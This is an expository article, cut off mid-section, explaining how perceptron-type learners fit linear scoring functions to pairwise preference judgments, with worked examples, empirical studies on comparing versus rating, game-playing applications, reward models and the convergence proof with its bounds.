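# Learning a scoring function from pairwise judgments with perceptron updates

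## Pairwise judgments, scoring functions and the perceptron

Learning from pairwise judgments is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to score items from people's judgments about which of two items is better. The items can be anything people can compare, such as texts, search results or positions in a game. From many such judgments, the program builds a scoring function, which gives each item a number and can therefore rank items that nobody has compared. Perceptron-type learners, which are among the simplest programs for this, compute scores from a list of weights and change the weights only when the scores contradict a judgment.

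### Scores that agree with judgments

The learner sees an item only through its feature vector, the list of numbers that describes it. Suppose the items are short encyclopedia articles, and the two features are the number of sources an article cites and the number of misspelled words in it. Article a cites three sources and has one misspelling, so its feature vector is (3, 1). Article b has (1, 0) and article c has (2, 4). A linear scoring function multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

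s(x) = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

With the weights (1, −1), sources raise an article's score and misspellings lower it. Article a scores 2, b scores 1 and c scores −2.

A score agrees with a judgment when the preferred item gets the strictly higher number. If someone says that a is better than b, agreement means w · x_a > w · x_b, which is the same as

w · (x_a − x_b) > 0.

The vector in brackets, the preferred item's features minus the other item's, is the difference vector. It is all that a linear learner can use from the judgment. Here it is (2, 1), and its dot product with the weights (1, −1) is 1, so these weights rank the two articles as the person did. The weights (1, −2) penalize misspellings more and give both articles a score of 1. That tie counts as a mistake because the scores don't reproduce the person's preference.

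The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the result. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note that, for the scores behind today's language models, pairwise data can determine the gaps between scores but not their absolute level. A score of 2 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other items.

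The score has to be linear in the features, but a feature can be any number computed from the item, including the product of two other features or the output of a large neural network.

### Why people compare instead of rating

One could instead ask people for the scores. A rater would give article a an 8 and article b a 6, and the learner would fit those numbers. If people err in the same way when they rate as when they compare, ratings should be strictly better, since two ratings show which is larger and by how much. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) sets out this argument and tests its assumption in seven experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs. For each task, the experimenters randomly assigned 100 workers either to compare items or to give each item a number. They then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive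 answers was larger.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when rating | Median time, comparing | Median time, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Misspellings in a paragraph | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
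| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and search results have no correct answer, so "error" in those two rows is the rate at which workers disagreed with one another. Comparing had a lower error rate in every row except taglines, and it was faster in all seven. With only about fifty workers in each group, a gap of three or four points is weak evidence by itself. Nearly all the gaps favor comparing, which is more persuasive, and the time savings are large in every row.

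A comparison carries less information than a number, so comparisons can have fewer errors per answer and still give worse estimates of the items' underlying scores. The same paper therefore estimated these scores from five workers' comparisons and from five workers' ratings, for the three tasks that allowed it. Comparisons gave a clearly smaller squared error for city distances (0.168 against 0.330), a somewhat smaller one for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), and practically the same one for misspellings (0.358 against 0.350). These results are consistent with a theorem in the paper. If the noise is Gaussian, the error falls at the same rate for both methods as the number of answers grows, so the choice between them depends mostly on how much noisier a rating is than a comparison.

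Ratings can be noisier than pairwise judgments because a rater has to remember a scale, while someone who only has to say which of two pictures looks sharper doesn't need one. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that even after careful training, these scales differ between people, and one person's scale can shift from day to day.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, measured the effect using the same people and items for both kinds of judgment. Fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of Chinese painting, rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on aspects such as composition and brush technique, and also compared them in pairs. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for the rankings from comparisons and 0.697 for those from ratings. The experts made 45,900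 comparisons and only 3,750 ratings, but the rankings from comparisons still agreed more when Zhao and colleagues equalized the number of judgments.

Comparisons and ratings do not always measure quite the same thing, though. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) studied computer-generated gestures that accompany speech. People again agreed with each other more when comparing than when rating, but the two methods' rankings correlated only moderately. The time difference was about six seconds per comparison, too small to matter in most studies.

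The best-known example in machine learning is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots by asking people to compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long. They found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. To test whether comparisons help the learner as well as the person, the researchers replaced the human with a program that knew every clip's true score. On the robot tasks, fitting comparisons worked much better than fitting the true scores, probably because those scores varied so widely in size. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

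Comparisons have drawbacks too. Fifty paintings make 1,225 pairs, and Zhao and colleagues had their experts judge only half of them. Comparisons also don't set an absolute scale. They can show that one landscape is better than another, but not whether either is good, or how the landscapes rank against a portrait that nobody compared them with. Zhao and colleagues set the scale using paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on.

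A subtler problem is that putting two items side by side makes small differences conspicuous, whether or not they matter. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) examines AI models that judge recordings of speech. One of them, UniSRM, gave a clip almost the same rating after the experimenters added a second of silence at each end. When it had to choose between clips, its preference for the padded one fell to 0.069. The effect was less clear in other models, and this evidence comes from models rather than people, but people are probably susceptible too.

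A learner that only has to rank items does not need a fixed scale. However, if a cue unrelated to quality influences the judgments, the learner will learn that cue too.

### The classification perceptron

Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, proposed the perceptron as a model of how a brain might store what it learns. The machine that followed had 400 light sensors, which read an image of 20 by 20 pixels. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), it sorted images into two classes by computing a linear function of the pixels. The modern perceptron, with weights w and input x, predicts the first class if w · x is positive and the second if it is negative. If the prediction is correct, the weights stay the same. If it is wrong, the perceptron adds x to the weights when the correct answer was the first class and subtracts x when it was the second. Updating only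 after a mistake came slightly later than the perceptron itself. In the 1958 paper, the experimenter typically forced the right response and strengthened the active connections every time, whatever the machine would have answered unaided. Rosenblatt (1962) then defined an error-correction procedure in which a correct response changes nothing.

The perceptron needs little change to learn from pairwise judgments instead of pictures. The difference vector replaces the picture, and the correct answer is always "positive". *Multiclass Linear Perceptrons with Multiplicative Margins* (Rachkovskij, Osipov and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for many classes, in which each class has its own weights. After a mistake, the learner raises the score of the right class and lowers the score of the class that wrongly came out on top. The paper also describes a problem that shows why a tie has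 to count as a mistake. A learner that starts with all its weights at zero gives everything the same score, so if it counted ties as successes, it would never update its weights.

A learner with a fixed set of judgments usually goes through them more than once. Each run through the whole set is called a pass. With the three judgments "a over b", "b over c" and "a over c", a pass consists of three checks and at most three updates. A set of judgments is separable if some weight vector satisfies all of them. These three are separable because the weights (1, −1) satisfy them with score gaps of 1, 3 and 4.

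The margin measures how comfortably a weight vector does this. It is the smallest of the gaps after scaling the weights to length one. Without the scaling, doubling the weights would double the gaps. The vector (1, −1) has length √2, so its margin is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The weights (2, −1) put the articles in the same order with a margin of about 0.89. Novikoff (1963) gave a short proof of the perceptron's classical guarantee in *On Convergence Proofs for Perceptrons*: if the pairs are separable, the corrections eventually stop.

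### Orders and cycles

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between a and b and between b and c, it also holds between a and c. "Taller than" is transitive, and so is "has a higher score than", because scores are numbers. Therefore no scoring function, linear or not, can match judgments that form a cycle. The judgments "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a" would require s(a) > s(b) > s(c) > s(a), which is impossible because no number is larger than itself. In terms of difference vectors, the three vectors of such a cycle add up to zero, so their products with w also add up to zero and cannot all be positive.

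People sometimes produce cycles even when they judge carefully. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers the first box to the second because its red ball is prettier and she is indifferent between the others. She prefers the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue one. Each choice is sensible, but no three scores for the boxes can represent all three choices. The smallest cycle has two judgments, as when someone prefers a to b on Monday and b to a on Tuesday.

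If the judgments contain no cycle, some scoring function will fit them. The lecture notes *Choice, Preferences and Utility* state the standard theorem that, for a finite set of items, numbers can represent a person's preferences exactly when those preferences cover every pair and are transitive, with ties allowed. If the judgments cover only some pairs, having no cycle is enough, because we can order the items so that each preferred item comes before the one it was preferred to, then number them from last to first.

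A linear score may not fit the judgments even when they contain no cycle. Suppose the only feature is an article's length, and a reader prefers an article of 500 words both to one of 100 and to one of 2,000. A positive weight favours the longest article and a negative weight the shortest, so the judgments are not separable. A better feature, such as the distance from 500 words, would make them separable. If the judgments did contain a cycle, no feature of the single items could make them separable.

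### Uses

Scores of this kind have many everyday uses. A chess program can score the position after each legal move and play the move with the best score. Its programmer can train the weights on judgments that the position after a master's move is better than the positions after the other moves. Search engines order pages by score. When Microsoft launched Bing in 2009, it used RankNet, which learns its scores from pairs of documents.

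The most prominent use now is the reward model, a scoring function that developers fit to people's judgments and then use to train another model, usually a language model. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from a public collection of such judgments, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, another answers Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the person prefers the second answer. In the simplest reward model, the features are numbers that a language model computes while reading the question and the answer, 768 of them for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3, and the score is again the weighted sum of the features. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one answer grows smoothly with the score difference, and they adjust the whole network along with the final weights.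 Christiano and colleagues needed only 900 comparisons, less than an hour of human work, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips.

Anyone who trains a scoring function with perceptron updates needs to know whether the updates ever stop. In practice, they also have to decide when to stop them, because the available judgments are only a sample of those the score will have to match later. People contradict themselves and each other, so it also matters what the learner does, and what any single score can still achieve, when the judgments conflict.

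## How a single judgment changes the weights

A linear learner treats each judgment as a condition on its weights. If a and b are the feature vectors of two items, the judgment that a is better than b requires

w · (a − b) > 0.

Utgoff and Clouse (1991), in *Two Kinds of Training Information for Evaluation Function Learning*, derived this condition for programs that have to choose a good next move. The judgment supplies the difference vector Δ = a − b, which makes it a linear inequality in the weights. With two features, each weight vector is a point in a plane, and the inequality excludes the line through the origin perpendicular to Δ and everything on one side of it. Several judgments together leave a wedge of acceptable weights, or nothing if they are not separable. Any point in the wedge satisfies all the judgments, so the task is easier than finding one particular scoring function.

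Linear classifiers usually add a constant, called the bias, to the weighted sum. A pairwise learner doesn't need one, because the constant appears in both scores and cancels in their difference. Any feature with the same value for both items also cancels. If someone compares two answers to the same question, the question's length cancels. It can affect the ranking only through a feature that combines it with the answer, such as the ratio of answer length to question length.

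This cancellation helps when only items within a group are comparable. Shen and Joshi (2005), in *Ranking and Reranking with Perceptron*, ranked candidate grammatical analyses, about 27 for each of 36,000 training sentences. A good analysis of one sentence doesn't have to outscore a bad analysis of another. A learner that sorted candidates with cut-off scores would need separate cut-offs for every sentence, but one that compares pairs from the same sentence needs none.

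Some versions of the method store each judgment twice, with a − b as a positive example and b − a as a negative one. The negative example requires w · (b − a) < 0, which is the original inequality multiplied by −1. The updates are also identical, since subtracting b − a is the same as adding a − b. The reversed pair is redundant unless the learner has a bias. Without reversed pairs, a learner with a bias could satisfy every example just by raising the bias, and it would have learned only that the item named first is better.

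### A worked example

Three articles are described by their numbers of sources and illustrations, with A = (3, 1), B = (1, 2) and C = (2, 3). A reader prefers A to B, C to A, and C to B. The learner starts with weights (0, 0), counts a tie as a mistake, and adds the difference vector after each mistake.

| Judgment | Difference vector | Score gap before the check | Weights after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
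| A over B | (2, −1) | 0 | (2, −1) |
| C over A | (−1, 2) | −4 | (1, 1) |
| C over B | (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) |

On the second pass the gaps are 1, 1 and 2, so nothing changes. The final scores are 5 for C, 4 for A and 3 for B, which gives the order C, A, B.

After the first update, the weights reward sources and penalize illustrations, because A has more sources and fewer illustrations than B. The reader never said that illustrations were bad, and the second judgment reverses the penalty.

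An update always raises the gap for the judgment that caused it by the squared length of the difference vector, because (w + Δ) · Δ = w · Δ + ‖Δ‖². In the example, the second update raised the gap for "C over A" by 5, from −4 to 1. For another judgment with difference vector Δ′, the gap changes by Δ · Δ′, which may be negative. The second update lowered the gap for "A over B" from 5 to 1. If that gap had fallen to zero or below, the learner would have had to update on that judgment again on the next pass. When the judgments are separable, the number of these repeat updates is limited.

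"C over B" never caused an update. Its difference vector is the sum of the other two, so any weights that satisfy those judgments also satisfy this one. If it had come first, however, it would have moved the weights straight from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and no further updates would have been needed.

### How far to move

The basic rule has a version with an adjustable step size η, also called the learning rate:

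w ← w + ηΔ, if w · Δ ≤ 0.

If the weights start at zero, the step size η does not affect the ranking. With η = 0.1, each weight is always exactly one tenth of what it would be with η = 1, so the learner makes the same mistakes. The step size matters when the weights start somewhere else, because it determines how quickly the judgments outweigh the starting values.

A fixed step can be too short to correct the mistake or much longer than necessary, as Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, point out. If the gap for "C over A" had been −12, adding the difference vector would have left it at −7. Utgoff and Clouse instead used absolute correction, an older rule that calculates the step from the size of the mistake. It requires the new gap to be 1, so (w + cΔ) · Δ = 1, and solving for c gives

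w ← w + cΔ, with c = (1 − w · Δ) / ‖Δ‖².

The scores were costs, so the preferred item needed the lower score and the target difference was −1. The size of 1 is arbitrary, since any difference in the right direction satisfies the judgment.

Crammer, Dekel and colleagues developed a family of learners in *Online Passive-Aggressive Algorithms* (2006) that update their weights by solving small optimization problems of this kind. In the version that Goetschalckx and colleagues tested, the learner chooses the weight vector closest to its current weights that gives the required gap. The shortest change that achieves this is along Δ, which gives the formula above.

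Correcting each mistake completely can be slower. On the three articles, absolute correction needs four updates instead of two, because each correction undoes part of the previous one. It ends at about (0.39, 0.69), where A beats B by only 0.08. Goetschalckx and colleagues compared the rules on route-planning tasks in which a simulated expert improved the program's routes. The fixed-step learners generally did better than the passive-aggressive ones, although passive-aggressive rules had shown advantages in classification. One reason they give is that a rule that fully corrects every mistake also gives full weight to every error in the feedback. They also tried a step proportional to the number of changes the expert had to make. That rule tended to do best when the learner lacked a feature the expert could see, but it did worst on a noise-free task with four travelling salespeople.

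Another variant changes when the learner moves. Shen and Joshi update the weights whenever the gap is at or below a threshold τ, even if the preferred item already has the higher score:

w ← w + Δ, if w · Δ ≤ τ.

The threshold is meant to avoid narrow wins, which a slightly different item could overturn. A learner can also meet a fixed threshold by making its weight vector longer, as happens with the three articles. A threshold of 1 causes two further updates, and the weights finish at (2, 2), which gives the same ranking and margin as (1, 1). The margin could not have improved here, because no other direction has a wider one. Shen and Joshi prove that, in general, a large enough threshold makes the final margin at least close to half the best possible one.

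A learner can also skip the check and add the difference vector after every judgment. This is close to how Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned from recorded expert moves in the 1960s. As Utgoff and Clouse describe it, the program counted how often each feature was higher in the preferred move and how often it was lower. Each feature's weight was the difference between these two counts divided by their sum. For the three articles, this formula gives the weights (1/3, 1/3), which again rank them C, A, B.

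However, updating after every judgment can leave separable judgments unsatisfied. Suppose the training set contains "A over B" ten times and the other two judgments once each. The difference vectors add up to (20, −7), and these weights wrongly put A above C. More passes only multiply this vector, so the ranking never changes. The mistake-driven learner stops adding "A over B" once it gets that judgment right, and it again reaches (1, 1).

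With few and noisy judgments, updating after every judgment can still work better. In *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*, Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025) simulated 20 users who each chose the solution they preferred from 100 pairs. They measured regret as the share of the best achievable utility that a user lost by getting the learner's final solution.

| Task and choice of pairs | Regret, updating every time | Regret, updating after mistakes |
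|---|---|---|
| Configuring a computer, older method | 6.6% | 14.6% |
| Configuring a computer, new method | 7.7% | 8.9% |
| Planning a route, older method | 2.7% | 12.1% |
| Planning a route, new method | 1.1% | 1.2% |

The new method selects pairs that are promising, dissimilar and hard to rank with the current weights. The two rules perform almost equally well with those pairs, so the large differences in the other rows depend on which questions users were asked. My best guess is that the differences come from lost information, because a mistake-driven learner that processes each answer only once makes no use of the answers it predicted correctly. Defresne and colleagues also tested a graded rule, whose steps shrink smoothly as the gap grows.

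### Multiplying weights and replacing dot products

All these rules add something to the weights. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015) also describe a rule that multiplies them:

wᵢ ← wᵢ exp(ηΔᵢ) / Z.

The learner starts with equal weights, and dividing by Z makes them sum to one after each update. If η is ln 2, then before this division a weight doubles when the preferred item is higher by one on that feature and halves when it is lower by one. With starting weights of (0.5, 0.5) and a difference vector of (1, −1), the new weights are (0.8, 0.2). Weights cannot become negative, so a feature that makes items worse needs a second copy with its sign reversed.

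Multiplying the weights is useful when only a few of many features matter. Kivinen, Warmuth and Auer (1997), in *The Perceptron algorithm versus Winnow*, compared the perceptron with Winnow, a classifier that multiplies its weights, on learning rules of the form "yes if at least one of these k features is present", where the k features come from a set of N. Winnow makes at most on the order of k log N mistakes. An opponent who picks the examples can force the basic perceptron to make 2k(N − k + 1) + 1 mistakes, or 5,989 when three of 1,000 features matter. In that case, even the best possible additive learner can be forced to make 501.

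The perceptron also did worse than Winnow on random examples, so the result does not depend on an adversary choosing the examples. This is partly because a perceptron that starts at zero makes the same predictions if the feature space is rotated, so it cannot favour solutions that use only a few of the original features. Winnow can, but its advantage shrinks when most features matter and each example contains only a few. These results concern classification, but the pairwise rule is additive in the same way. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove a guarantee for their multiplicative rule that also worsens only logarithmically with the number of features.

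Additive updates have an advantage of their own, which is that they work with kernels. A kernel K(x, x′) is a function that measures the similarity of two items and equals a dot product in some larger feature space. Starting from zero, the weights are always a sum of difference vectors. If judgment j prefers aⱼ to bⱼ and has caused mⱼ updates, then w is the sum of mⱼ(aⱼ − bⱼ) over all judgments. The learner can therefore keep the counts instead of the weights and compute the score as

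s(x) = Σⱼ mⱼ [K(aⱼ, x) − K(bⱼ, x)].

An item scores highly if it resembles the winners of the judgments the learner got wrong more than it resembles the losers. A kernel function measures this resemblance. With a single feature x, the kernel (1 + xx′)² lets the score depend on x² without the learner computing it. The score can then match a reader who prefers a 500-word article to one of 100 words or one of 2,000, since 1,000x − x² is highest at 500. Kernels can also compare items that are not lists of numbers, such as the tree diagrams of sentences. However, the learner has to store the items from every judgment that caused an update, so scoring a new item takes longer as they accumulate.

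### Towers of Hanoi

Utgoff and Clouse tested how much a program gains from knowing an expert's choices. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The state-preference program learned from a simulated expert, a brute-force search for the best move. It treated the position the expert chose as better than every alternative, and applied absolute correction whenever its scores disagreed with that ranking.

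The other program used temporal-difference learning, which corrects earlier predictions using later ones. It estimated the number of moves left and adjusted each estimate towards one plus the estimate for the best following position, without using the expert. A third program combined the two methods and used the expert only when its latest prediction had been off by more than 0.9. Training ended when a program solved the puzzle optimally or its weights began to repeat.

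| Program | Weight changes with 3, 4 and 5 disks | Questions to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal difference | 1,308; 10,301; no solution | none |
| State preference | 5; 9; 11 | 7; 30; 31 |
| Combined | 35; 131; 409 | 6; 14; 24 |

With five disks, the temporal-difference program's weights cycled, while the other two programs learned to solve the puzzle optimally. Utgoff and Clouse explain that no linear function of their features could give every position its exact distance from the goal. No linear function could order all the positions correctly either, but getting enough of the order right was apparently easier.

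The counts make the difference between the learning rules look larger than it is, because the expert's choices were always optimal and the state-preference program applied each calculated correction in full, while the temporal-difference program applied only a tenth of it. Utgoff and Clouse wanted to show that a program can learn one set of weights from both sources, not to hold a contest between the rules. The combined program did learn from both, and it asked fewer questions than the state-preference program.

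The feature list includes a constant equal to 1, whose weight acts as a bias. This helps a program that must predict exact distances, but the bias cancels in the state-preference program. The difference in that feature between two states is always zero, so its weight never changes.

### Backgammon

Tesauro (1988), in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, had already applied comparisons to a harder game, backgammon. He recorded 400 games in which he played both sides, and trained neural networks to prefer the position after his chosen move to those after the other legal moves (typically about 20). His earlier networks had learned to give each move a numerical score. Someone had to supply those scores, although experts don't usually think in such numbers.

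Tesauro divided the positions into five categories and set aside 200 from each for testing. The largest category, which covered everything except the closing stages, had about 4,000 training positions. On its test positions, the earlier network's best-scoring move matched Tesauro's own choice 58% of the time, and the new network's matched it 65% of the time. In the four smaller categories, the match rate changed by +1, +6, −2 and +6 percentage points. The combined system also won 64% of 2,000 games against Gammontool, a commercial program, compared with 59% of 500 for its predecessor. It won about 42% of its games against Tesauro, up from an estimated 35%.

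The improvement in the largest category amounts to only 14 test positions, so its exact size is uncertain, but the results against both opponents show an improvement. The networks' input changed along with the switch to comparison training. The new networks read the board after the move, while the old ones used an elaborate description of the move itself. The new networks were also far smaller, with about 300 weights instead of 8,000, so extra capacity cannot explain the gain. They had no hidden units, the intermediate units that let a network compute nonlinear functions, and adding some did not help, for reasons Tesauro could not explain.

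Tesauro called these networks "perceptrons" because they had no hidden units, but he trained them with back-propagation rather than the perceptron rule. Back-propagation calculates how each weight contributes to the error in the output and adjusts the weight accordingly. The output is a number between 0 and 1, so some error remains even when the network ranks the right move higher, and the weights keep changing. His results therefore support learning linear scores from comparisons, but they are not evidence about updating only after mistakes.

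### Two mirrored halves

A network that takes two positions as input and outputs which is better can give inconsistent answers. It might prefer a when a is on the left but b when the two are swapped, or its preferences might form a cycle. Tesauro designed his network so that neither can happen.

He split it into two halves, each of which reads only one position. The halves have identical weights up to their last layer, where the weights of one half are the negatives of the other's. If f(a) is the number that the first half computes for position a, the second half contributes −f(b), and the output depends only on

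f(a) − f(b).

Swapping the positions reverses the sign of f(a) − f(b), so the network gives the same verdict whichever position comes first. Its preferences can't form a cycle, because each position has a single score. Both properties hold however many hidden layers each half contains, as long as no connection crosses between the halves. Without hidden units, f(a) is w · a and the difference is w · (a − b), the same quantity that the perceptron rule checks.

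The design also saves work because the computer has to store only one half of the network and, after training, can score each legal move separately and play the best. Because the score describes the position itself, Tesauro expected it to be useful for decisions about doubling the stakes, which depend on how good a position is and not just on which move is best.

Reward models for language models have the same structure. One network scores each of the two answers separately, reading it together with the question, and training depends on the difference between the scores. The graded rule that Defresne and colleagues tested fits linear scores with the same Bradley–Terry objective. In later training, the language model may produce only a single answer, so developers need a network that can score an answer by itself, not one that can only compare two.

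## Why the updates stop when some scoring function fits

If the judgments are separable, a perceptron-type learner makes only a limited number of updates, even though an update can undo an earlier correction. The limit depends on the length of the longest difference vector and on the margin.

This result is the perceptron convergence theorem. It was already one of the most often re-proved results in the field when Novikoff published his short proof, and some early proofs had been unclear enough to make people doubt the theorem. Novikoff showed that the updates must end but did not write out the maximum number of updates. Later proofs do, including the one in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds* (Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2013).

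### The proof

Let u be a weight vector of length one that satisfies every judgment with margin γ, so that u · Δ ≥ γ for every difference vector Δ. The updates don't use u, and the proof requires only that u exists. Let D be the length of the longest difference vector, and let wₖ be the learner's weight vector after k updates, starting from w₀ = 0.

The proof tracks the overlap u · w and the squared length ‖w‖². If the k-th update adds Δ, the overlap becomes

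u · wₖ = u · wₖ₋₁ + u · Δ ≥ u · wₖ₋₁ + γ.

It starts at zero and rises by at least γ each time, so after k updates

u · wₖ ≥ kγ.

This doesn't yet show that w is turning towards u, because the overlap would also grow if w simply became longer. The second step therefore limits the length:

‖wₖ‖² = ‖wₖ₋₁‖² + 2wₖ₋₁ · Δ + ‖Δ‖².

The learner updates only after a mistake, which means that wₖ₋₁ · Δ is zero or negative. The last term is at most D². The squared length therefore grows by at most D² per update, and

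‖wₖ‖² ≤ kD².

Since u has length one, the overlap u · wₖ cannot exceed the length of wₖ (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Putting the pieces together gives

kγ ≤ u · wₖ ≤ ‖wₖ‖ ≤ √k · D,

and dividing by γ√k and squaring gives

k ≤ D²/γ².

The left side of the chain grows in proportion to k and the right side only in proportion to √k, so the updates must stop before the left side exceeds the right.

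In the proof, only the bound on the weight vector's length depends on the learner having made a mistake. A learner that adds the difference vector after every judgment gains overlap just as quickly, but the squared length of its weight vector can grow by more than D² at a time. This is why such a learner could keep ranking A above C forever in the earlier example where "A over B" appeared ten times.

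If no item's feature vector is longer than R, no difference vector is longer than 2R, and the limit becomes 4R²/γ². Novikoff's version also allows the learner to start from weights other than zero. For starting weights of length L, the same steps give at most D²/γ² + 2L/γ updates, where the second term allows for the extra updates needed to undo a bad start.

### The bound in numbers

In the three-article worked example, the longest difference vectors are (2, −1) and (−1, 2), so D² = 5. The best weight vector of length one is (1, 1)/√2, which gives a smallest gap of 1/√2, so γ² = 0.5. The theorem therefore allows at most 5/0.5 = 10 updates, and the learner made two.

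| Updates so far | Weights | Overlap with u | Lower limit kγ | Squared length | Upper limit kD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 | 10 |

The overlap grew as slowly as possible. The learner finished early because the gap at its second mistake was −4, so the squared length changed by 2 × (−4) + 5 = −3 and the weight vector became shorter. The proof ignores this effect and counts every mistake as a tie.

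The limit based on item lengths is much looser here. The longest article vector is (2, 3), so R² = 13 and the limit is 4 × 13/0.5 = 104. Most of the increase comes from the choice of zero point for each feature. Subtracting 2 from every source count and every illustration count leaves the difference vectors unchanged but reduces R² to 2 and the limit to 16. D is the better choice when the difference vectors are available.

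For items of length at most 1 and a margin of 0.1, the limit is 4/0.01 = 400 updates. Halving the margin raises the limit to 1,600.

In other cases the learner makes as many updates as the theorem allows. Suppose there are 100 features and 100 judgments, and in each judgment the preferred item is higher by one on a different feature and equal on all the others. The learner finds a tie when it first checks each judgment, so it makes 100 updates. Here D is 1, and the best weight vector of length one has 0.1 in every position, so γ is 0.1 and D²/γ² is also 100.

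No learner could avoid these mistakes if an opponent chose the judgments. The opponent could show it the same 100 pairs, wait for each prediction, and then declare the other item better. Some vector made up of 0.1s and −0.1s would still fit all the answers. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel, 2025) cites the general result. With d features and vectors of length at most one, an opponent can force any learner to make on the order of min(1/γ², d) mistakes. So when there are many features, no other rule can improve much on 1/γ² in the worst case. With few features and a tiny margin, the result does not rule out better methods.

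### What does not enter the bound

The number of features does not appear in D²/γ², so the theorem also covers kernels that correspond to an enormous number of features, as long as the difference vectors have limited length. *Learning Depth-3 Circuits with Polynomial Savings* (2026) relies on this property in its full result on learning a class of logical circuits.

The number of features can still matter indirectly, because every feature on which two items differ makes their difference vector longer. If 10,000 irrelevant features can each differ by one, they can raise D² by 10,000 without widening the margin. The theorem is therefore consistent with the result of Kivinen and colleagues, who showed that an opponent can force a perceptron to make thousands of mistakes when only three of 1,000 features matter.

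The limit does not depend directly on the number of judgments either, so a million judgments have the same limit as a thousand if D and γ are the same. Adding judgments can only lengthen the longest difference vector or narrow the margin. A single pair with an unusually large difference raises the limit less than the formula suggests. Mohri and Rostamizadeh keep the actual lengths in their proof, which lets D² be replaced by the average squared length of the vectors that caused updates.

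The order of the judgments doesn't affect the limit, although it can change how many updates the learner makes. Novikoff requires only that every judgment keeps coming up, since otherwise the learner might never correct one it has wrong. To finish sooner, he suggested choosing an order that corrects with long vectors pointing well inside the region of acceptable weights. If one difference vector is the sum of two others, as with "C over B" in the worked example, adding it once has the same effect as adding the other two.

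### What the theorem does not guarantee

The learner stops at the first weight vector that satisfies all the judgments, which need not be a good one. Suppose it starts with the weights (5, 3) in the three-article example. The gaps are 7, 1 and 8, so it makes no updates. Its margin is 1/√34, or about 0.17, while the best available is 0.71. Rachkovskij and colleagues note that, more generally, a classifier's boundary can separate the classes and still end up arbitrarily close to a training example.

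Different weights can also fit the same three judgments. The weights (1, 1) and (5, 3) both put the articles in the order C, A, B. But a new article with four sources and no illustrations scores below C with the first weights (4 against 5) and above it with the second (20 against 19), and the three judgments don't determine which ranking is right.

The limit also applies to updates, not passes. In the worst case, a learner makes only one mistake per pass, so 400 updates could take 400 passes, plus one more to confirm that no mistakes remain. With 100,000 judgments, that is about 40 million checks. The running time therefore depends on the number of judgments, even if the number of updates doesn't.

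For unseen pairs, the theorem gives no guarantee by itself, but it leads to one if the training judgments and the new judgment come independently from the same source. The lecture notes *Perceptrons* (2024) present an argument that goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Imagine training on N + 1 judgments until the updates stop. At most D²/γ² of those judgments ever caused an update. Any other judgment could have been left out without changing the run, and the final weights would still get it right. If one judgment, picked at random, had been held back for testing, the chance of getting it wrong would therefore be at most

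(D²/γ²) / (N + 1),

averaged over the possible samples. With a limit of 400 updates and 9,999 training judgments, this is 4%. With fewer than 400 judgments it exceeds 100% and is useless.

Pairwise judgments often violate the independence condition because the same item appears in many pairs. The 1,225 pairs among fifty paintings contain less information about new paintings than 1,225 pairs that shared no paintings would. Shen and Joshi mention the cautious remedy of counting only k − 1 pairs from each list of k items when calculating such a guarantee, which leaves 49 pairs for fifty paintings.

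### Requiring a gap

Shen and Joshi's Theorem 1 bounds the number of updates and guarantees a minimum margin for the variant that updates whenever the gap is at or below a threshold τ. Their version can require larger gaps for some pairs than for others, but the formulas here treat all pairs equally.

Only the length step of the proof changes. At an update, w · Δ may now be as large as τ, so the squared length can grow by 2τ + 4R² instead of 4R². The rest of the argument goes through as before and gives

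k ≤ (2τ + 4R²)/γ².

When the learner stops, every gap is larger than τ. To get the margin, one divides the gaps by the length of w. That length is at most √(k(2τ + 4R²)), and inserting the limit on k turns this into (2τ + 4R²)/γ. The final margin is therefore at least

γ · τ/(2τ + 4R²).

For items of length at most 1 and a best possible margin of 0.1, the guarantees are as follows.

| Threshold τ | Most updates possible | Guaranteed margin |
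|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | above 0 |
| 2 | 800 | 0.025 |
| 18 | 4,000 | 0.045 |
| 198 | 40,000 | 0.0495 |

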